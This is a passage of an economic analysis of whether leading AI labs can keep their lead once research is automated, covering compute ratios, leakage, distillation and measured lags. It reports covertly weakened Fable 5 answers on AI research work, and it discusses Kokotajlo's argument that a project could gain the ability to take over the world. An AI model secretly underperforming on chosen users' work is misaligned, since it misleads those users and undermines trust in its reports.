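The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 to compare four labs with OpenAI, which probably had the most compute. The last row is for a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute, which is the position of many Chinese and open-model companies, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Lab | Compute relative to OpenAI's | κ with a square-root return | Months to repeat 12 months of progress, fixed compute | Lag in the long run, compute doubling every 6 months |
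|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.95 | 12.6 | 0.8 months |
| Anthropic | 68% | 0.83 | 14.5 | 3.3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 57% | 0.76 | 15.9 | 4.8 months |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 0.59 | 20.2 | 9.0 months |
| A lab with a tenth of the compute | 10% | 0.32 | 38 | 20 months |

The table's figures cover all of a lab's compute, including the part that serves customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on them, so the two were closer in research compute than in total compute. The totals are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic had about 75% of OpenAI's data centre power at the end of 2025, but its reported spending on compute that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's long-run lag would be 2.5 months based on the power figure and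 7.5 months based on the spending figure.

The follower's compute relative to the leader's also changes over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had about 54% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later. The follower's lag settles at a constant length only if both labs' compute stocks grow at the same rate.

If the leader stopped, growing compute would shorten the follower's catch-up time too. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up with equal compute and 6 months with half as much. If both labs had first paused for two years while still adding chips, the follower with equal compute would need 1.2 months.

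### Research with the leader's own models

Suppose the leader uses its sixth model to build its seventh, and the seventh to build its eighth. If it then sells access to the eighth, a follower can use that model to build a ninth without paying to develop the sixth or seventh. A fast follower could therefore reach or even pass the frontier while spending far less on research. If so, self-improvement would not secure the leader's position, because rivals could use each model it released to improve their own research.

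The research equation shows how far this can go. Let the holdback, h, be the distance in log software level between the leader's best internal model and the best model that others can use. A follower that does its research with that outside model has researchers at the leader's level minus h, but the difficulty of its problems still depends on its own level. With equal chips, the leader's harder problems still lower the log of its relative pace by βG, but its better researchers now raise it by λh instead of λG. The leader is faster as long as λh is larger than βG, and slower once the gap has grown past that point. If r is above 1, the gap therefore settles at:

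G = (λ/β) · h = r · h

If r is below 1, the follower gets close enough that its own models are better than the ones it can rent. It then switches to them, and the gap closes as it would have without access.

If the leader's internal model always has four times the software level of the best model on sale, and r is 1.2, the leader's software settles at 4^1.2, or about 5.3, times the follower's. Without access to the leader's models, the ratio had reached 1,260 by month 16. With access, the lead in months shrinks towards zero as progress accelerates, and is less than two weeks by month 16.

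If the follower has a fraction κ of the leader's compute, the shortage adds (1/β) · ln(1/κ) to the gap. In the same example, the ratio settles at 8 if the follower has half the leader's compute and at 21 if it has a tenth. So access to the leader's models limits the gap even for a follower with very few chips, provided it can run as many copies of the rented model as its own chips would allow.

The formula also assumes a constant h. If the leader releases every model a fixed number of months after first using it internally, h grows as research speeds up, and so does the gap. A follower gains from access only if its own lag is longer than the release delay, because otherwise its own model is already better than the one on sale. For example, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from general use, then released a public version, Claude Fable 5, in June (Shen 2026,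 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). A rival three months behind would have gained about a month from that release, or less if Anthropic had used the model internally before April.

### Can the leader refuse?

The main weakness of the fast-follower argument is that the leader chooses h. The leader can keep its best model for its own researchers, offer it only to selected customers, or limit how much any customer may use it. It can also sell a model that is good at everything except AI research. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), announced safeguards that make the model less useful for work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

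These safeguards were invisible at first, so a researcher could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, after a backlash from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible but did not remove them. The holdback that matters for a follower is therefore the one in research ability, which can be much larger than the gap in general benchmark scores.

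A government can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the White House ordered that no foreign national should use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). A follower that relied on those models to do its research would have suddenly lost the ability to continue it.

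Terms of service are harder to enforce. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said the Chinese lab Moonshot had used Fable to develop its K3 model by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Egypt Independent reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business had denied accusations of distillation. If a follower can get around the terms this way, the leader's choice of h matters less.

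Access to the leader's models can save a follower some compute, but it does not replace the follower's own. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation generates training data on American companies' infrastructure, which frees the follower's chips for other work. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, on patchy evidence, that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. If a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could do all its research with a third of the usual compute, its κ would rise from 0.32 to 0.55. The lab would then need 22 months instead of 38 to match twelve months of the leader's progress.

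The follower also has to train its own model, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months, and do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning. In the r = 1.2 example, the leader's software improves 15-fold between months 9 and 12. A follower that began a training run in month 9 with everything the leader then knew would finish with a model already far out of date. The settling point r·h leaves out this delay, so it is too low when progress is very fast.

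Some proposals would reduce the holdback. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests allowing labs to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The main aim is to slow the acceleration, but the group also expects the public to get models before the labs' own researchers can use them. If the leader released every model within those nine months, both labs could do research with the same models. In the equation, the leader would still face harder problems but would no longer have better AI researchers, so with equal chips the gap would close whatever the value of r.

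Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, described a stricter rule in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it that way. The holdback would be negative, because the follower's researchers would be better than the leader's, and the follower would overtake the leader. The ban would then apply to the new leader. Howard does not want to slow AI progress, and offered the rule as a test of whether labs that call for a slowdown mean it.

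### A follower without automation

At the other extreme is a lab that uses no AI in its research, perhaps because its government forbids it. If its human staff stays the same size, its equation has no feedback from better software to faster research:

ds/dt = k₀ · e^(−β·s)

Here k₀ is the pace of the human staff when S is 1. Suppose two labs are level when one of them automates fully and becomes eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's median speedup. As before, λ is 1 and the automated lab's software at first doubles every two months. After a year, the human lab's software is about 1.5 times as good as at the start, whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. The automated lab's software is about 1,200 times as good if r is 1.2 and 11 times as good if r is 0.7. In both cases, the human lab is almost 11 months behind.

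With r at 0.7, the ratio of the automated lab's software level to the human lab's rises from 7 after one year to 18 after two, whereas two automated labs with equal chips would converge. The automated lab slows down as its problems get harder, but its workforce still grows with its software, while the human lab's does not. In the long run, the automated lab's software improves in proportion to t^2.3 and the human lab's in proportion to t^0.7.

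Renting the leader's models would help the human lab a great deal. With the fourfold holdback and equal chips, a lab that did all its research with rented models would end up behind by a factor of 5.3 if r is 1.2, or 2.6 if r is 0.7.

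## Diffusion and leakage from leader to follower

A follower can learn from the leader without renting its AI models, by reading its papers, hiring its staff, studying its products or stealing its secrets. Formal models usually represent all of this with one extra term in the follower's equation, and the form of that term largely determines whether the follower keeps up once research accelerates. As before, formulas and figures without a named source are unpublished derivations from the research equation.

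### Three ways to write leakage

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated farmers adopt new techniques sooner. They proposed two models of the gap between the technology in use and the best technology known.

One way to model diffusion is with a fixed delay. People adopt every technique a set time after its invention, and education shortens that time. If the delay between two labs is D months, the follower knows everything the leader knew D months ago, so it is never more than D months behind. The capability gap can be as large as the leader's progress over the last D months, and this maximum grows as research speeds up. A follower that is already less than D months behind gains nothing from the leakage.

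Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed delay was unrealistic, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques quickly when doing so would bring larger profits. In their other model, people close a fixed share of the gap in each period. If the best known technology improves at a steady rate, the gap settles at a size proportional to that rate, because adoption can match faster discovery only when the gap is larger. The diffusion rate, δ, is the share of the gap that a follower closes each month.

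Leakage can also depend on how many discoveries the leader makes rather than how many months pass. Suppose the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each time the leader's software doubles. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, leakage becomes ten times as fast too.

### When the gap grows despite diffusion

To add monthly diffusion to the baseline model of two labs with equal chips, we give the follower a second source of progress:

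ds_F/dt = k · e^(c·s_F) + δ · G

Here s_F is the follower's log software level, G is the leader's lead over it on the same scale, and c is the strength of the feedback from better software to faster research. The leader progresses at its own rate g and learns nothing from the follower. The follower's own research runs at g · e^(−cG), so the gap changes at the rate:

dG/dt = g · (1 − e^(−cG)) − δ · G

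For a small gap, the term in brackets is approximately cG, which gives:

dG/dt ≈ (c·g − δ) · G

The gap therefore grows if c·g is larger than δ. The product c·g is the monthly rate at which the leader's better researchers would widen a small gap if nothing leaked. If r is below 1, c is negative, so the gap closes even without diffusion, and diffusion makes it close sooner.

In the running example, r is 1.2 and λ is 1, so c is about 0.167. Software doubles every two months at first, so g is about 0.35 and c·g is about 0.058 a month. The only published δ for this kind of model is Gan's 0.106 a month. With that value, diffusion shrinks the gap at first because δ is larger than c·g. The leader starts to pull away once c·g exceeds 0.106, when its software doubles in less than about 1.1 months. It reaches that speed around eight months after it automates.

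This δ may not apply to log software level, because Gan fitted it on a different scale, a capability index. The index runs from 0, for an AI that automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the index were linear in log software level, a 10.6% share of the gap would mean the same on both scales. Nothing in Gan's model implies this linear relationship, so the value of 1.1 months is only an illustration.

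The lag τ shrinks by roughly the fraction δ each month, whatever the value of r, because the gap G is about τ·g and g grows at the rate c·g. With δ = 0.106, the lag halves about every six and a half months. The capability gap can therefore grow even while the lag shrinks.

The table compares the forms of leakage in the running example, starting with a three-month lag at month 3. The rate in the last row matches 10.6% a month when software doubles every two months.

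| What leaks to the follower | Ratio of software levels, month 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Lag at month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 | 6.4 | 15 | 1,260 | 3 months |
| Everything, after two months | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 260 | 2 months |
| 10.6% of the gap each month | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 11 | 0.6 months |
| 19% of the gap per doubling of the leader's software | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1 day |

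With monthly diffusion, the gap starts to widen again around month 9, slightly later than the test for small gaps predicts. With leakage per doubling, the gap never starts to widen again, because faster research speeds up the leakage as much as it speeds up the widening. The follower therefore gains ground whenever more than 11% of the gap leaks per doubling, regardless of research speed.

The example's λ of 1 is high. If λ is 0.3 and r is still 1.2, c is 0.05, and with diffusion at 10.6% a month the leader pulls away only when its software doubles in less than ten days. Starting from a two-month doubling time, it would need about four years to reach that speed. Full automation could make research faster from the outset. With Davidson and Houlden's median eightfold speedup, c·g starts at about 0.09, just below the diffusion rate of 0.106. In their model, c·g then falls because r declines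 as software approaches its ceiling. Diffusion would therefore narrow the gap as soon as both labs had automated, although the leader would already have opened a wide gap by automating first.

### Followers with fewer chips

A follower with fewer chips than the leader falls steadily further behind in months if nothing leaks. Monthly diffusion stops this. If the follower's own research runs at a fraction κ of the leader's pace at the same software level, it loses 1 − κ months each month through slower research and regains about δ·τ through diffusion. Its lag settles at roughly:

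τ = (1 − κ)/δ

With a δ of 0.106 and a square-root return to compute, the lag settles at about 2.8 months for a follower with half the leader's chips and 6.4 months for one with a tenth. The gap at that lag is about (1 − κ)·g/δ, so it is still proportional to the leader's speed, as in Nelson and Phelps's model. A steady lag alone is weak evidence about δ, because a well-equipped lab that copies little can have the same lag as a poorly equipped one that copies a lot.

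A fixed delay also limits the lag. In the running example, a follower with half the chips goes from three months behind to six by month 13. If everything leaks after six months, the lag stays at six months. But by month 16, that lag puts the follower's software behind the leader's by a factor of about 30,000.

### How diffusion works across a wide gap

The formula above makes diffusion proportional to the gap in log software level. Nelson and Phelps used the gap in levels, which gives more help to a follower that is far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare their version with a "logistic" one, in which diffusion weakens with distance because distant technologies may be harder to adopt. In terms of the two labs' software levels, S_L and S_F, the follower's growth rate from diffusion is:

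- δ · (S_L/S_F − 1) in Nelson and Phelps's version
- δ · ln(S_L/S_F) in the log version
- δ · (1 − S_F/S_L) in the logistic version

All three are nearly equal when the gap is small, so the test of c·g against δ is the same for each, but they differ greatly when the gap is wide. The table shows the ratio of software levels where a follower that does no research of its own would settle if δ is 0.106.

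| Leader's software doubles every | Nelson and Phelps | Log | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.0 | no limit |
| 2 months | 4.3 | 26 | no limit |

Logistic diffusion adds at most δ to the follower's growth rate, however much there is to copy. If the leader's growth rate exceeds the rate the follower achieves through its own research by more than δ, the gap grows forever.

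Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two economic versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found more support for the logistic one. Their estimates implied that a country needed an average of about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960 to grow as fast as the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind, though Benhabib and Spiegel do not count this as a formal test.

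An AI lab can also lack what it needs to use another lab's methods, though it has little else in common with a country where most adults never finished primary school. Some methods work only at large scale, and others may require a model that can already do most of the research. If diffusion between labs also weakens as the gap between them grows, a follower that falls too far behind during the leader's first months of automation may not be able to catch up.

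### Gan's leader and follower

Gan models two countries on the way from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, a path that takes the leader 18 months at full speed. If F is the leader's capability on the 0-to-1 index and F_B is the follower's, the follower's equation is:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · 10^(F_B) + δ · (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a pace set by *a*, doubles every year as the follower adds chips, and rises tenfold between the two milestones as its models improve. The second term is diffusion, which stops if the follower takes the lead.

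At the start, the follower is six months behind, or about 0.058 on the index. Diffusion adds 0.0062 a month to the follower's index and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so 81% of its progress comes from the leader.

Gan is mainly interested in catch-up time, meaning how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. Without diffusion, and with equal and constant chips, catch-up time is the same as the lag. With diffusion it is longer, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and closing it takes:

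T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

With Gan's starting values, this formula gives about 16 months. The follower closes the first half of the gap in five months but needs eleven for the second half, which it has to cover mostly through its own research. In the full model, growing compute and better models speed up that research and reduce the total to 12 months.

The same reasoning shows how slowly a leader can advance and still keep its lead. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ. A leader that is at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. In the full model, the leader stays ahead if it uses only about 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5% and puts extra compute into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

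Staying barely ahead leaves the leader no time to respond if it later has to stop. Whenever the leader moves more slowly than the follower, counting what the follower gains from diffusion, the gap shrinks, and so does the time the follower would need to catch up. If both countries race at full speed, that catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months.

Catch-up time can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Suppose both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and the follower, which mostly copies the leader, then secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes immediately, 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two. The added chips speed up the follower's own research but leave δ unchanged, so waiting helps a follower more if it relies entirely on its own research. After two years, such a follower's catch-up time is 28% of its initial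 value, compared with 48% for the one that mostly copies.

The leader can try to lengthen the follower's catch-up time by reducing diffusion or by slowing the follower's own research. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

These results depend on inputs that are judgements. Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve from the AI Futures Project, which estimated China's distance from the United States at 4–8 months and about a year. The 81% share and the δ of 0.106 were chosen to make the equation fit Gan's lag and catch-up time. In the simple version with constant speeds and the same catch-up time, a four-month lag raises the share from diffusion to 94%, and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58%. Stretching the leader's 18-month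 path to 36 months hardly changes either fitted value.

The fit also implies that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, which is what a lab with 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, which is what many Chinese companies have, would reach 32%. When Gan raises the follower's own research to 27% of the leader's pace and keeps the six-month lag, the catch-up time falls to 9.1 months. At 42%, it falls to 7.6 months. The extreme case is the 4.4 months mentioned earlier, for a follower with equal compute and no diffusion. The twelve-month estimate may therefore be too long, unless Chinese labs use their chips much less effectively than American ones.

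Gan's equation also assumes that diffusion does not speed up as research does. Along its full-speed path, the leader's pace rises about 28-fold in 18 months, but the follower still closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019) had already argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that leaks would lag behind research. In a "soft" takeoff, AI progress resembles the industrial revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. The essay argues against the common view that no single project could come to dominate the world in such a takeoff because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

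Kokotajlo replied that a project could extend its lead even if the rest of the world discovered far more in total. In his toy model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations has access to more ideas than any other. If access to more ideas also speeds up research, its lead over the second-best project grows quickly.

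This only works if the hoard stays secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, even if research went 10 to 100 times as fast, because the same kinds of people would work in the same kinds of institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than a single project.

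A project that hoards its best ideas gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for about five years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through large losses. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that, in a soft takeoff, some project would gain the ability to take over the world.

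Kokotajlo later found that this argument confuses a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a flaw that matters most when most progress is public. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. This is like a strong wind pushing both of the two cars on a ramp. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

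For example, suppose a project has 120 secret ideas and the field as a whole produces ten a month, so the project has a twelve-month lead. If public research speeds up and the field produces 100 ideas a month, the same 120 ideas give a lead of just over one month. To keep its twelve-month lead, the project would need 1,200 secret ideas. The review concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

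This effect occurs even if nothing leaks from the leader. Public research speeds up both labs at the same time, just as growing stocks of chips do, so it shortens the lag without narrowing the gap. The effect depends on the public share of research staying high. If the leading labs automate their research and stop publishing, they may soon produce most of the progress themselves. With no public research, the lag stays constant, as in the baseline model. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

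### Do leaks speed up as much as research?

The review does not settle whether slow leaks could offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. A commenter suggested that society's ability to spy and leak might not speed up along with technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but could not say whether it would matter enough.

In the two-lab model, the outcome depends on how δ responds to research speed. If δ stays constant and r remains above 1, the leader eventually wins. If δ rises in proportion to research speed, the outcome depends on how much leaks per doubling and can favour the follower permanently. In an intermediate case, where δ rises with the square root of research speed, the gap in the running example starts to grow after about twelve months, when software doubles every 18 days, instead of after eight.

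Even a constant δ assumes that more ideas leak each month as the gap grows. Kokotajlo's original assumption favoured the leader more. If spies can steal ten ideas a month, that is 8% of a hoard of 120 but less than 1% of a hoard of 1,200, so both the number and the size of leaks matter.

Automation could make leaks rarer. People now carry ideas between labs when they change jobs or talk to friends, and faster research doesn't make them do either more often. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI workforce would keep secrets much better than a human one, because AI workers cannot leave the building and the company can monitor everything they write and erase their memories. A small human team could direct thousands of them while other employees knew little about the project. Even so, it calls a completely secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, partly because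 the company would need to raise money, large data centres are visible, and foreign intelligence agencies could discover the project. Training may also require contact with customers.

But the leaks that remain could be worth more. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because they also exist in code, documents and people's heads. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. If one sentence about a new training method saves the follower a month of work today, then once research is much faster, it might save what would take years at today's pace. The follower's own AI researchers could help it turn a vague hint into a working method more quickly. And if the follower can do its research with a model the leader has released, as Whitfill suggests, a single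 release gives it the benefit of many earlier discoveries.

The form of leakage also affects what happens if the leader stops. If leaks depended only on new discoveries, they would stop when the leader did. Gan's follower would then have only its own research and would need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. But old secrets would probably continue to leak, so modeling leakage as a share of the gap per month fits a halted leader better, even if modeling it per discovery turns out to fit a race better.

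Theft of the leader's weights, which a reply to Whitfill describes as likely, would close the gap at once. If a successful theft happened at random about every nine and a half months, the follower would on average close 10.6% of the gap each month, the same as with Gan's δ. But until a theft, the gap would grow as if nothing leaked. It would then drop to almost nothing, and grow again if the leader still had better methods or more chips. A follower with fewer chips could also run fewer copies of the stolen model, so it would do less research even with the same software.

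## How fast trailing developers have caught up so far

Gan's diffusion rate is based on a judgement about how far China trails the United States. Test scores of released models give a more direct estimate of the starting lag. They also give some evidence on the follower's relative research speed, κ, and the diffusion rate, δ.

### Measured lags

The leading American labs are close together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's new Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, which also scores 166, about six weeks before Google's model. But these gaps change with every release. Google's model from early September scored 157. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart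 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which widened Gemini 4 Argon's gap to the leader from three points to eight.

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and which often come from labs short of compute.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first scored at least as high on the Progress Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

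The table also includes figures from Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Test | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
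| METR's task horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity version of the Epoch index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 3, 2026 | 3 months (31 points) | Raschka |

The measured lag depends on the method as well as the date. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag in early 2026 rises from four months to six.

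The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, the private benchmarks better show how far behind these models are at doing research.

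### Less compute or worse methods?

A follower may trail because it has less compute or because it doesn't know the leader's methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate these causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, their regression is:

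ln[y/(1 − y)] = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect covers improvements that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", lets one company's models score higher than another's with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. According to this equation, a follower with the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute would score about 40% where the leader scores 60%.

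Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But the training compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, a far larger factor than these differences. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the variation, and good methods matter most for making small models that perform well.

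Efficiency also varies widely within labs. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, an AI model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Two AI models from the same lab can differ more in efficiency than the typical models of two rival labs, a variation that the two-lab model omits because it gives each lab a single software level.

The regression may understate the value of short-lived secrets. It gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole study period, so if a lab had a method to itself for six months before others copied it, the advantage would mostly show up in the remainder or the period effect. A developer's secret sauce can also include training on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which may belong to a rival.

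These results show how compute affects a finished model, not the speed of research, so they don't give a value for κ. They do imply that a follower with much less training compute would still trail at the frontier even if it learned all of the leader's methods.

### How labs with few chips keep up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute might catch up. A shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because one that doubles the efficiency of both still leaves a tenfold gap.

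A lab short of chips could invent better algorithms. The shortage encourages researchers to try risky ideas that save compute, and a small training run costs less if it fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leading labs pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Major advances such as reasoning models came from labs with plenty of compute, and Epoch AI expects that to continue.

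Trailing developers can replicate a leader's discoveries quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their model weights. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for compute-intensive research.

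Training on a rival's outputs favours the follower most clearly, and it requires little data. About 4 billion tokens can pass on much of the reasoning skill of DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. However, small models can't acquire all of a larger model's skill this way. On a graduate-level science test, R1 scored 71.5%, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

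Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two index points of it. At the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found, software would have become about 1.8 times as efficient in that time, leaving about a sixfold difference in compute to explain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the remaining difference is about fourfold.

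Both figures are consistent with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving from training on rivals' outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. But a single pair of models is weak evidence because efficiency varies so much within one company.

### Do developers improve more when they are further behind?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring a catch-up rate. It uses ratings from LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The data include 106 occasions between March 2024 and September 2026 when a new model became the top-rated model of one of 12 developers. For each of eight categories, such as coding, maths and creative writing, the paper compares how far the developer's old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model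 improved on the old one.

The catch-up coefficient is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. For every 10 additional points a developer trails by in a category, its next top model improves by 4.8 points more. On average, the developers changed their top model about nine times in 30 months, or once every 3.4 months. If the coefficient measured diffusion, δ would be about 0.19 a month, nearly twice Gan's value.

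Part of the effect could be regression to the mean. A model whose rating is too low by chance seems further behind than it is, and its successor seems to improve more than it really did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also randomly split 116,257 votes into two halves and rated the same models on each. Any apparent catch-up between the halves had to be noise, and it produced a coefficient of about 0.10. Noise in the votes therefore can't explain most of the result.

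Real but temporary weaknesses cause the same problem. A developer may release a model that is weaker at maths than its models usually are, then fix this in the next one without learning anything from its rivals. If developers really closed 48% of the gap with each release, the new model's rating would depend on the old model's rating and the best rival's, with weights of 0.52 and 0.48. When Raman and colleagues estimate the two weights separately, they get 0.36 for the old model and −0.08 for the rival (standard error 0.12), so a stronger rival in a category doesn't predict a stronger next model.

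This is a serious problem for reading 0.48 as diffusion, but it doesn't rule out diffusion. The regression removes the average change in each quarter, so it can't detect a new method that spreads to every developer and improves all categories at once.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the leaderboard. A lab that trails in creative writing can train its next model to write the way LM Arena's voters prefer, which raises the model's rating but does little for its ability to do AI research. This might partly explain why the gap between the leaderboard's best and tenth-best models fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Voters may also find it harder to tell models apart as the answers get better. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, the average gap between open and closed models hardly changed.

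### What the lags imply for diffusion

We can estimate δ from a lag if we assume that the lag has settled at τ months. Each month, the follower's own research and what it learns from the leader must then carry it as far as the leader went in a month when it was at the same stage. From the research equation, this gives approximately:

κ · e^(γτ) + δ · τ = 1

As before, γ reflects growing compute and is about 0.058 a month. The table shows the implied δ for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. It uses the earlier values of κ, which are 0.32 for a follower that doesn't train on the leader's outputs and 0.55 for one that does.

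| Lag | δ if κ is 0.32 | δ if κ is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 6 months | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 9 months | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Gan's value of 0.106 is within this range, but the range is too wide to predict what happens after full automation. In the running example, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the leader pulls away immediately if δ is 0.05 or less. If δ is 0.15, it pulls away only once its software doubles in less than 23 days.

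The value of κ is also in doubt, because compute doesn't determine the order of the top labs. Based on compute alone, Anthropic should drift towards being about three months behind OpenAI, but it was level with OpenAI in October 2026 and set the record in November. Either Anthropic uses its compute more efficiently, or total compute is a poor measure of what a lab spends on research.

### Telling erosion from compounding

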